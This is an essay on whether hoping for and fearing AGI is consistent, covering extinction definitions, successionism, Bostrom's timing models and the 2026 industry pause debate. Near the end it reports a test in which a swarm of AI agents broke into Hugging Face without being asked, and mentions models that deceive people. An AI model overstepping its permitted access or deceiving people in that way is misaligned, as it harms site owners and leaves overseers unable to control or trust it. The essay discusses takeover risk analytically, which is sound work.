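Many sceptics reject both expectations because they doubt that AGI will transform society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the question of whether it will do so comes before the question of whether it will help or harm. They call anyone who expects a transformation, good or bad, a "transformationalist". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is only likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong sceptics think that nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

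In the numerical example, if the forecaster cut her probability of AGI from 80% to 20% and changed nothing else, the probability of a very good outcome would fall from 36% to 9% and that of catastrophe from 24% to 6%. Both fall by three quarters, so someone who dismisses the fear because they doubt AGI will be built has to discount the hope by the same proportion.

Much of the dispute is about whether technological progress can stay exponential. Kurzweil thinks each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that growth under competition always meets limits and follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. But forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, whereas Fisher and Severini put the American figure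 at about 92% and still rising.

Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, the world would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep producing new ideas at the same pace. Transformationalists expect AI to supply that extra effort and far more. Sceptics reply that AI may speed up the easy tasks and leave the hard ones as bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument, but one they could meet if they claim only that a transformation is likely.

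The best-known rival view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think utopian and dystopian visions both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

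Their case for slowness is that a new method takes time to have an effect, because someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Electric power barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories. Testing is also slow where errors can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because nobody could let them learn by crashing.

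Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that capability must turn into power, meaning the ability to change the world, because people can decide what they allow a system to do. They think the owners of a paperclip maximiser would shut it down long before anyone gave it a factory, because it would fail early trials, for example by stealing paperclips from a shop when someone asked for them quickly. The harms they do expect, such as job losses, inequality and surveillance, mostly belong in the "something in between" row of the table.

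Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but this figure reflected the limits of their measurements, and further observation resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could do the same for misalignment. A forecaster can accept this and keep her 24% estimate for now, if she is ready to change it sharply when the evidence comes in.

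The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption, and that AI companies can immediately use their own systems to speed up research. On self-driving cars, it argues that the world itself cannot impose a limit of decades, because a teenager learns to drive in a few months. In its view, the machines learn less from each hour of practice, and that could improve. This is a fair point, although the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move.

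The two sides disagree even about the present. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and they say much of the other use was for routine work such as transcribing notes.

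In November 2025 both teams signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, clarifying their disagreement. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that if someone built and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. So Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that strong AGI would be transformative if it came soon, but doubt that it will. They also expect safeguards outside the AI to provide much of the control over it, while the *AI 2027* team expects such safeguards to fail against superhuman systems.

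Current economic figures do little to settle the matter because, as the joint statement shows, the *AI 2027* team also expects AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. He thought this fitted the "normal" view well, and it does, but it fits the *AI 2027* team's view too. Predictions on which the sides differ would be better tests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that events have already falsified such predictions or soon will.

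Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise between the two views may be inconsistent, because each view has its own account of how technology affects society. That is a good reason not to mix their assumptions in a single scenario, but someone can still be unsure which account is right. A doctor can think an infection 60% likely and an allergy 40% likely without believing that the patient has both. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

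### Does "paradise or extinction" predict anything?

A critic may accept that the position is consistent but still call it empty, because people who believe AGI could lead to either paradise or extinction can claim to have been right whatever happens.

Bostrom replies in *The Future of Humanity* that prediction is a matter of degree. A forecaster who can rule out even one scenario, or who has grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others, has predicted something. The distant future may even be easier to predict than the near future. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, but we can predict that she will have arrived after five hours.

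A surgeon who says that an operation will either cure or kill a patient is ruling out that the patient will stay the same. Likewise, someone who says that AGI will bring one extreme or the other would be wrong if AGI were everywhere for fifty years and people still commuted and paid rent much as they do now. The forecaster in the numerical example took less risk of being wrong, since she gave the middle outcomes a 20% probability, but her conditional claims are more informative. She predicts that outcomes will depend heavily on the machines' goals and on who controls them, which researchers can partly test on weaker systems.

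The objection works better against believers who never say what would count as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the concept is so imprecise that people might not recognize AGI even after someone had built it. A believer could then explain every year without utopia or catastrophe by saying that AGI had not arrived yet. To avoid this, he has to say in advance what a machine must be able to do to count as AGI, and preferably by when he expects it.

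### Hoping and fearing at once

Philosophers have generally held that hope and fear occur together. Spinoza wrote in his *Ethics* that neither exists without the other, because whoever hopes for something uncertain also imagines that it may not happen. Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, traced both to uncertainty. He argued that an event that would cause joy if it were certain causes hope when it is only probable, and that one that would cause grief causes fear. A mind that keeps turning from one possibility to the other therefore feels both.

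On a common modern account, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. People can hope for something unlikely, as some patients with an otherwise untreatable cancer do when they enter a drug trial. A pessimist who gives a very good outcome a 9% chance can therefore hope for it and be frightened at the same time. But someone who was certain that AGI would kill everyone, however carefully people built it, could only wish for a good outcome, not hope for one.

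## Is the hoped-for future itself a form of human extinction?

Someone's beliefs about AGI can be consistent even if their values are not. A person who fears that AGI might end the human species, but hopes it will help turn the species into something else, seems to fear and want the same event. Émile Torres has made this objection for several years. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what people mean by "humanity".

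### Torres's objection

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, discusses the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and others signed in May 2023. Most readers probably took it to mean the death of everyone on Earth. Torres argues that the worry behind the statement first spread among transhumanists and people with related views, whose ideologies Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group under the name TESCREAL. These people hope for a future full of posthumans, most of them digital, in which there might be few ordinary humans or none. They would not call that human extinction, even if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, because they use "humanity" to cover both our species and any successors who are good enough.

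Torres distinguishes several kinds of extinction, three of which matter here. Terminal extinction happens when our species disappears forever. Final extinction happens when our species disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Suppose parents began editing their children's genes, the edited children grew into a new species, and the last unedited person died peacefully in old age. That would be terminal but not final extinction. If machines without consciousness replaced us instead, that would be both terminal and normative extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy anything.

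The paperclip maximiser would cause terminal and normative extinction but not, strictly speaking, final extinction, because the machine would be a successor. Torres thinks people with TESCREAL views fear only final and normative extinction, and that terminal extinction would not trouble them once posthumans had arrived.

Several leading writers do define "human" as broadly as Torres says. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres (2025) quotes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, use it for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Others use the ordinary sense. Many effective altruists worry about AI, and the reference entry *Human extinction* on their site, the EA Forum, defines the term as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. *Extinction of the human species*, a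 2025 review, treats extinction as only one part of existential risk, alongside collapse without recovery and some dystopias.

Someone who always uses "humanity" to mean "our species and its worthy successors" can consistently fear the end of humanity and hope for its posthuman future. Torres has found that a speaker and a listener can agree on a sentence but disagree about what it means. The ambiguity matters, but less for AI disasters than for most other subjects, because a machine that killed everyone would cause extinction in both senses. People who warn of such a disaster can be telling the truth even if they also plan a future their listeners never chose, though the listeners would still have good reason to ask about that future.

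### Why staying human can count as a catastrophe

The broad meaning goes back to 2002, when Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

He sorted these disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, perhaps from an engineered virus. In a "crunch", human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. In a "shriek", some kind of posthumanity arrives, but it achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny fraction of them.

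The crunch, in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman, is the category that bothers critics most. Bostrom thinks such a world has lost most of its potential, even if everyone in it is content. If all countries agreed to stop at today's medicine and computing, and the agreement held until the Earth became uninhabitable, people would go on living ordinary lives for hundreds of millions of years. On Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe.

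"Potential" has to mean potential for something. Bostrom's later wording refers to the potential for *desirable* future development, which makes the reliance on values explicit but does not settle whose values count. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) pointed out that an anarcho-primitivist might say life will reach its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Torres, then a sympathetic contributor to the field, thought no fact could settle such a dispute.

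The definition also fits awkwardly with the danger from AI. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, which he defines as the extinction of intelligent life from Earth. But the superintelligence would be intelligent and from Earth, and might, as Torres notes, count as "humanity" on Bostrom's wording. If so, the first half of the definition doesn't cover the paperclip maximiser, which counts as a catastrophe only because it wastes the future's potential. Bostrom obviously did not mean to exclude the deaths of eight billion people, but his wording makes them easy to overlook.

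*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects instead to what the definition leaves out. It argues that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high and so puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser class. Bostrom does class a world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, as "endurable" for humanity, though he calls them extremely horrible and says they might be terminal for the people they persecute.

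### Who decides what would be a loss?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a wider criticism in *Democratising Risk*, a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They argue that the field's founding outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", rests on three beliefs. Transhumanism provides the picture of a better, posthuman life. Total utilitarianism adds up the value in all lives, so a future with vastly more happy lives is vastly better. Strong longtermism holds that protecting such a future is an overwhelming moral duty. Someone who accepts all three will see the loss of a huge posthuman civilisation as the worst thing that could happen, and may think exceptional measures are justified to prevent it.

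Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not share these values. Researchers in the field often speak for humanity, yet they define humanity's greatest loss by the beliefs of a small group, and those beliefs suit some of the elites who are adding to the danger. Some evidence suggests that the values are unusual. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was by far the larger one, because only the second war would end humanity's future. Most people say the larger difference is between peace and the first war.

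The chapter also describes the practical danger of "response risk", Cremer and Kemp's term for the possibility that researchers will recommend measures that do more harm than good. For example, someone who believes that trillions of future lives depend on preventing one invention might come to see permanent surveillance of everybody now alive as a small sacrifice. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, involve more people in judging risks, and separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of whether that would be bad.

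One reply in the field's defense is that its concern with extinction does not depend on the three beliefs. In their introduction to the anthology, Beard and Hobson accept that the field began with transhumanists who feared that AI threatened both their technological utopia and human survival. But they add that researchers from outside this group joined later because they also thought extreme risks were important, though for different reasons.

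Holding these values also does not commit a person to one policy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) rejects the idea that AI is the next step on a predestined path to a cosmic future, but argues that even people who believe in the cosmic stakes should first make the risk negligible, for instance below 0.001% per century.

It is hard to keep values out of the definition. If an existential catastrophe is simply the end of *Homo sapiens*, then one would occur if our descendants evolved over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and kinder species. Torres called this the "Problem of Good Extinction" and described the outcome as "positively desirable". Cremer and Kemp can answer that researchers should study how likely such a change is and let the public judge it. That seems right, but somebody still has to choose which outcomes are worth studying, and that choice also involves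 values. Their demand for openness and wider participation is easier to meet than the demand to separate research cleanly from values.

### Four possible endings

People who say they oppose human extinction may care about different things. Some may want the species to continue, as a conservationist wants tigers to. Some may care about the people now alive. Others may want human values such as love, curiosity and fairness to live on in whoever comes next. Still others may care about conscious welfare, meaning how good life is for any being that can feel, whatever it is made of.

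The table shows how each of them would judge four futures in which *Homo sapiens* eventually disappears. It assumes that the AI in the third row feels nothing, and that the successors in the fourth row are conscious and happy but took over by killing people.

| Future | Values the species | Values existing people | Values human values | Values conscious welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually choose to enhance themselves | Bad | Good | Good if the values last | Good |
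| People upload their minds | Bad | Good if an upload is the same person; otherwise mass death | Good if the values survive copying | Good if uploads are conscious; otherwise terrible |
| An AI kills everyone and values nothing we value | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Flourishing AI successors replace people without their consent | Bad | Bad | Bad, unless the successors come to share our values | Possibly very good |

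The hope looks most innocent when enhancement is gradual. Nobody has to die early, and each step might resemble a treatment that people already accept. Only someone who values the species itself has to object, and even that person might accept a future in which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans. But enhancement might not be voluntary for everyone. Parents would choose for children who cannot consent, and enhancement could become compulsory in practice for adults if no employer wanted unenhanced workers.

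Whether people would survive uploading depends on an unsolved problem about personal identity. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that an upload would not be you, because a computer can run two copies of the same program. If both copies were you, and one were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once, and if one died, you would be both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci therefore calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. The argument shows that two copies cannot both be the original person, but it leaves open whether a single copy could be. Some people may also care less about strict identity than about having someone carry on with their memories and plans. Still, if Pigliucci is right, a whole population could freely choose to upload and die, in the mistaken belief that they would survive.

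All four people condemn an AI that kills everyone and then makes paperclips, which is why people can share a worry about AI while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Their reasons differ. Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the condition afterwards. A disaster gets worse as more people die, but views differ on what Being Extinct adds to those deaths. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, it adds nothing, because nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence. On a further-loss view such as Parfit's, it makes the disaster much worse, because the whole future is lost. On a pro-extinctionist view, it makes the disaster less bad, because an empty world would be better than ours, though most people who think so still oppose killing anyone.

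Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, while Bostrom's writing fits the further-loss view. People who hold either view have strong reasons to stop the paperclip machine, so hoping for a posthuman future does not make an advocate's fear of catastrophe insincere.

Successors that nobody chose are the hardest case for the advocates. In a 2015 story by Torres, programmers upload the mind of a religious extremist, who copies himself into a population of superintelligent beings. Because they share his beliefs, they destroy humanity, then colonise space and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled much of its potential, so the 2002 definition does not clearly count this as an existential catastrophe, although Bostrom spent much of *Superintelligence* explaining how to prevent such a takeover. Torres suggested repairing the definition by making it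 refer to the present population, or to any future population that we care about. The story would then count as a catastrophe, but only because the definition now depends directly on values.

Someone who cares only about the total amount of conscious welfare has no such way out. If the successors were numerous and happy enough, their happiness would outweigh the murder of everyone now alive, and this person would have to prefer that future to one in which humanity continued as it is.

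### Consent, survival and continuity

Most advocates do not care solely about welfare, and they can distinguish the future they hope for from the one they fear in three ways. In the hoped-for future, people choose to change, those now alive are still there to enjoy it, and whatever comes afterwards still cares about much of what people care about. The future that the paperclip machine would bring about meets none of these conditions, and the first two also rule out successors who take over by force. On this view, advocates do not hope for the end of the species for its own sake, though it might end as a side effect of people getting what they want.

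This fits much of what advocates have written. In his 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, Bostrom wanted designers to make superintelligences place a high value on human survival. He later wrote that ceasing to be *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, but that this depended on what people changed into. He also counts some posthuman futures, which he calls shrieks and whimpers, as disasters.

A decision to transform humanity would affect billions of people, and no procedure exists by which they could consent or refuse. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about small groups deciding for everyone applies more strongly to this decision than to the definition, because a company that built a superintelligence could in practice make the choice before anyone had voted.

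Torres also doubts that ordinary people would survive for long. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres divides those who hope for posthumans into "pro-extinctionists", who want our species to die out, and "extinction neutralists", who do not mind whether it does. The philosopher Toby Ord, an example of a neutralist, has written that fulfilling our potential would probably transform us into something beyond present humanity, but he has never written that our species should then die out. Torres thinks the difference hardly matters, because posthumans would see that they could make better use of the resources ordinary humans consume, and would therefore have reason to get rid of us.

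This follows only if the posthumans want to get as much value as possible from every resource. People who thought that way would have turned every nature reserve into farmland. Posthumans who kept ordinary human attachments might look after their ancestors out of affection, or because they had promised to. But the worry is fair to raise against total utilitarians, who believe resources should be used in whatever way produces the most welfare.

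An advocate may also weigh consent and survival against other goods, which is a weaker commitment than it first appears. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately accept the sacrifice of all humanity if it were the only way, and a reliable way, to get godlike beings who still cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky does not think present methods offer anyone that choice, so his answer does not undermine his warning. But it shows that he would prefer some futures without any humans to humanity's survival, and listeners who don't share that preference are entitled to know about it.

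### Those who welcome replacement

Some people think it would be good for machines to replace humanity. In his book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described himself as an author "who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". He expected thinking machines, humanity's "artificial progeny", to take over, and he suggested ways to help this happen.

People now call this view successionism. Torres reports that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 on the "worthy successor", his term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. Faggella thinks creating one should be the great moral aim of AGI. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution,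 and thinks the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free.

The philosopher Derek Shiller has made the most explicit argument for replacing humans with artificial successors. He argues that if we can make the world much better for future generations with a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. Resources are finite, and at some point the resources that support a human life might support a better artificial one. The kind thing to do would then be to have artificial children instead of natural ones, and eventually to bring our species to an end. Shiller calls the argument speculative. It also assumes that a better life can replace a less good one, and that nothing is lost in the exchange except an amount of welfare.

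Successionists can consistently fear AI, because the idea of a worthy successor implies that a successor could be unworthy. Anyone who wants conscious machines to inherit the galaxy has good reason to fear unconscious ones that kill everybody. Torres also can't accuse Faggella or Shiller of using the word "humanity" to disguise their aims, since both say openly that they want something else to take over.

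It is hard to tell how many people agree with them. Torres considers the view close to mainstream in Silicon Valley and cites the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think that wiping out people would be good. But Lanier is describing only people he has met, and a symposium attracts those already interested. Torres also counts Altman and the investor Peter Thiel among those who want to supplant the species, but wanting to live forever in some form is very different from wanting everyone else replaced. Altman joined a waiting list in 2018 to have his brain preserved for uploading. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should endure, he hesitated before saying yes, and he also said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

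### Those who want neither future

In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns agrees with Bostrom that the survival of the species is not enough. She imagines a virus that leaves people alive but unable to reason, so that nobody can ever again write a song or make a discovery. She thinks humanity would then be over, and she thinks the same of a world where everyone lives in permanent misery.

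She counts replacement by uploads or AI as the end of humanity, even if the machines could do everything people can, and thinks it no better than ordinary extinction. She does not conclude that reason, culture and flourishing would be enough without human beings. If they were, it would make sense to stop trying to prolong our species and concentrate on building good machines before we die out. Borrowing from the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that it can matter to us which species writes the music, even if it doesn't matter from any wider point of view, because we feel kinship with our own kind. In the same way, a parent can refuse to swap her children for others without believing that hers are the most gifted in the school.

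A successionist will call this prejudice in favour of one's own species. But Finneron-Burns does not claim that a machine's suffering would count for less than a person's. She could agree that people should treat conscious machines well and still deny that humanity has a duty to make way for them.

Others reject the choice between a posthuman paradise and extinction. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the outlooks of MIRI, the technology investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Andreessen treats technology as the only unlimited source of growth and perhaps a way to the stars. DAIR hopes for a future of equity, collective healing and more widely distributed power, and neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it as an engine of growth.

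Torres's reasons for rejecting the posthuman future are more complicated than the attacks on Silicon Valley suggest. On an equivalence view, human extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered. The same should be true if people freely and painlessly turned into something else, and in 2015 Torres welcomed a future much like that. Torres now also has some sympathy for a "humanist" view on which the loss of our species would matter in itself, which would justify objecting even to a peaceful change. Without that view, the objection has to rest on the prediction that the change would not be peaceful or free.

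## Is it consistent to build what one fears, or to oppose what one hopes for?

What a person should do about AGI depends not only on their hopes and fears but also on what others will do in the meantime, whether the odds of a good outcome improve with time, and whose interests count. So someone who thinks AGI might kill everybody need not be inconsistent in running a company that is trying to build it, nor someone who longs for a posthuman future in campaigning to ban the machines that might bring it.

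### Building now or waiting

Suppose people could switch on a superintelligence today, with a 20% chance that it would kill everyone. They could instead wait ten years while researchers cut that risk by a tenth each year, to about 7% (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.07). But in those ten years, many people would die of diseases that the superintelligence might have cured.

Bostrom has examined this kind of choice in two papers, counting different people in each. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he mainly counts everyone who might ever live, and he begins with an apparent case for hurrying. If a civilisation could run minds on computers powered by the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10²⁹ possible lives. Even if all those people were biological, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

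But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years. Bostrom therefore holds that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, waiting ten years to remove 13 percentage points of risk is well worth it.

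Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that if a superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between building now and never building, then building with a risk *x* of killing everyone would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 was more than 40, which means *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

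The table applies his assumptions to the ten-year wait. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in forty dies each year.

| | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the machine kills everyone | 20% | 7% |
| Share of present people alive at the launch | 100% | 78% |
| Expected further life of someone alive now | 1,120 years | about 1,020 years |
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 80% | 93% |

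Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Someone who counts only present people should build now, because the third row matters most to them, while someone who counts all future people should wait, because of the fourth.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait for present people at 8.1 months on these figures, or 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50%. Counting future people does not mean waiting forever, since something else might destroy humanity first. The rule in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) is, in effect, to keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds from everything else. If everything else had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the wait in my example would last almost thirty years, until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%.

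Bostrom's result for present people depends heavily on his assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. By his own figure, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. At that rate, roughly 8% of present people would die in ten years, rather than 22%. Waiting would then give the average person about 1,200 years, more than building now would, and the best wait would be around ten years instead of eight months. This weakens the case for haste, even for someone who ignores future generations.

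Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation for a patient who will otherwise die. But a heart patient decides only for himself, whereas whoever launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people. By Bostrom's own analysis, those people would not all want it launched at the same time, because the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds.

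The two papers do not amount to a change of mind, since Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone concerned mainly with existing people would have to put more weight on speed. On the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the new paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, though it might form part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls the position that Bostrom's new paper supports "abhorrent".

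### Four policies

People who hope for AGI and fear it have drawn at least four different policies from those expectations. Each policy needs a further premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares still hope for superintelligence one day, but they want governments to stop AI development now. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. These positions are consistent if they think superintelligence can't yet be built safely. They can also reach this conclusion without counting future generations. At Yudkowsky's estimate of a 99.5% risk, building now would give present people an expected seven years of life (0.005 × 1,400), which is less than the 40 they could otherwise expect.

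They do need to believe that time will help and that governments can make a ban hold. To make the delay useful, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could guide the world through the transition. Bostrom lists many ways a ban could go wrong. Work might move to secret programmes or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the ban ended. Or the authorities enforcing the ban might become totalitarian and never let it end.

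The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to build AGI first so that they can build it safely. Altman told Elon Musk in a 2015 email, later made public through their lawsuit, that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if Anthropic did not build the technology, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would get it, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He calls Anthropic's approach "a middle way", which aims to make AI companies compete on safety.

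This policy depends on the premise that rivals will build AGI regardless, and on the less obvious premise that a careful company makes the race safer by joining it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30% to about 23%. But its money and discoveries may also make everyone hurry. If that raised both risks by half, to 45% and 15%, the overall risk would be 35%, and the careful company would have done better to stay out. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether joining raises or lowers the risk, and the company has a strong incentive to believe that joining lowers it.

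Accelerationists need to believe that the risk is small or that waiting will not reduce it. In Bostrom's basic model, if the starting risk is 1%, launching immediately is best at almost any rate of safety progress. If there is no safety progress, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%, because waiting would only let more people die. But accelerationists often say that nobody can stop AI, which is a poor reason for going faster, since people who can choose to speed it up can also choose not to.

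It may also be possible to hurry at one stage and wait at another. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until people can build AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it fully to use, because he expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers have the actual system to study. His suggestion works only if whoever has the finished system pauses just when using it would be most profitable.

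Relinquishment was the first of the four proposals to become well known. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He accepted that these technologies promised cures and much longer lives, but he wanted people to give up the most dangerous of them and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, much as countries had renounced biological weapons.

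Joy's position depends on the premise that no amount of research will make the technology safe enough, or at least that people should not bet on it. Governments would also have to detect cheating, which is difficult when the same research has peaceful uses. Giving something up because of its dangers is consistent with admiring its benefits. Joy's position is hard to reconcile only with a view like Bostrom's, which holds that permanently giving up the posthuman future would itself be an existential catastrophe.

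### Trapped in a race

A person who builds what he says he fears might be inconsistent, if his own beliefs and values give him better reasons to stop than to continue. He might be insincere, if he doesn't actually fear it. Or he might be trapped, if he wants everyone to slow down but thinks it would do no good to slow down by himself. A fisherman who sees that the cod are disappearing can vote for a limit on everyone's catch and still go out every morning until the limit takes effect, because the other boats would take whatever he left.

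Rival AI companies, like rival fishers, could try to agree on a limit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure may drive AI companies into a race to the bottom on safety. They could reduce the danger by testing systems together and sharing information, but fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter them.

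This became a practical problem in 2026. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid one. In July, Altman also said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026).

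Then, on September 12, Amodei published his essay. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed that, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

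Amodei said that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023 because companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compared studying that year's weak models to learn about dangerous ones to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from another year or two. Like Bostrom, he assumes that delay is worth more late in development than early. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop before development gets that far, assume the opposite.

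Anthropic's CEO proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him within hours. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

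Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money as a result. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei's essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to permit some conversations about safety. Altman had answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. In November a federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

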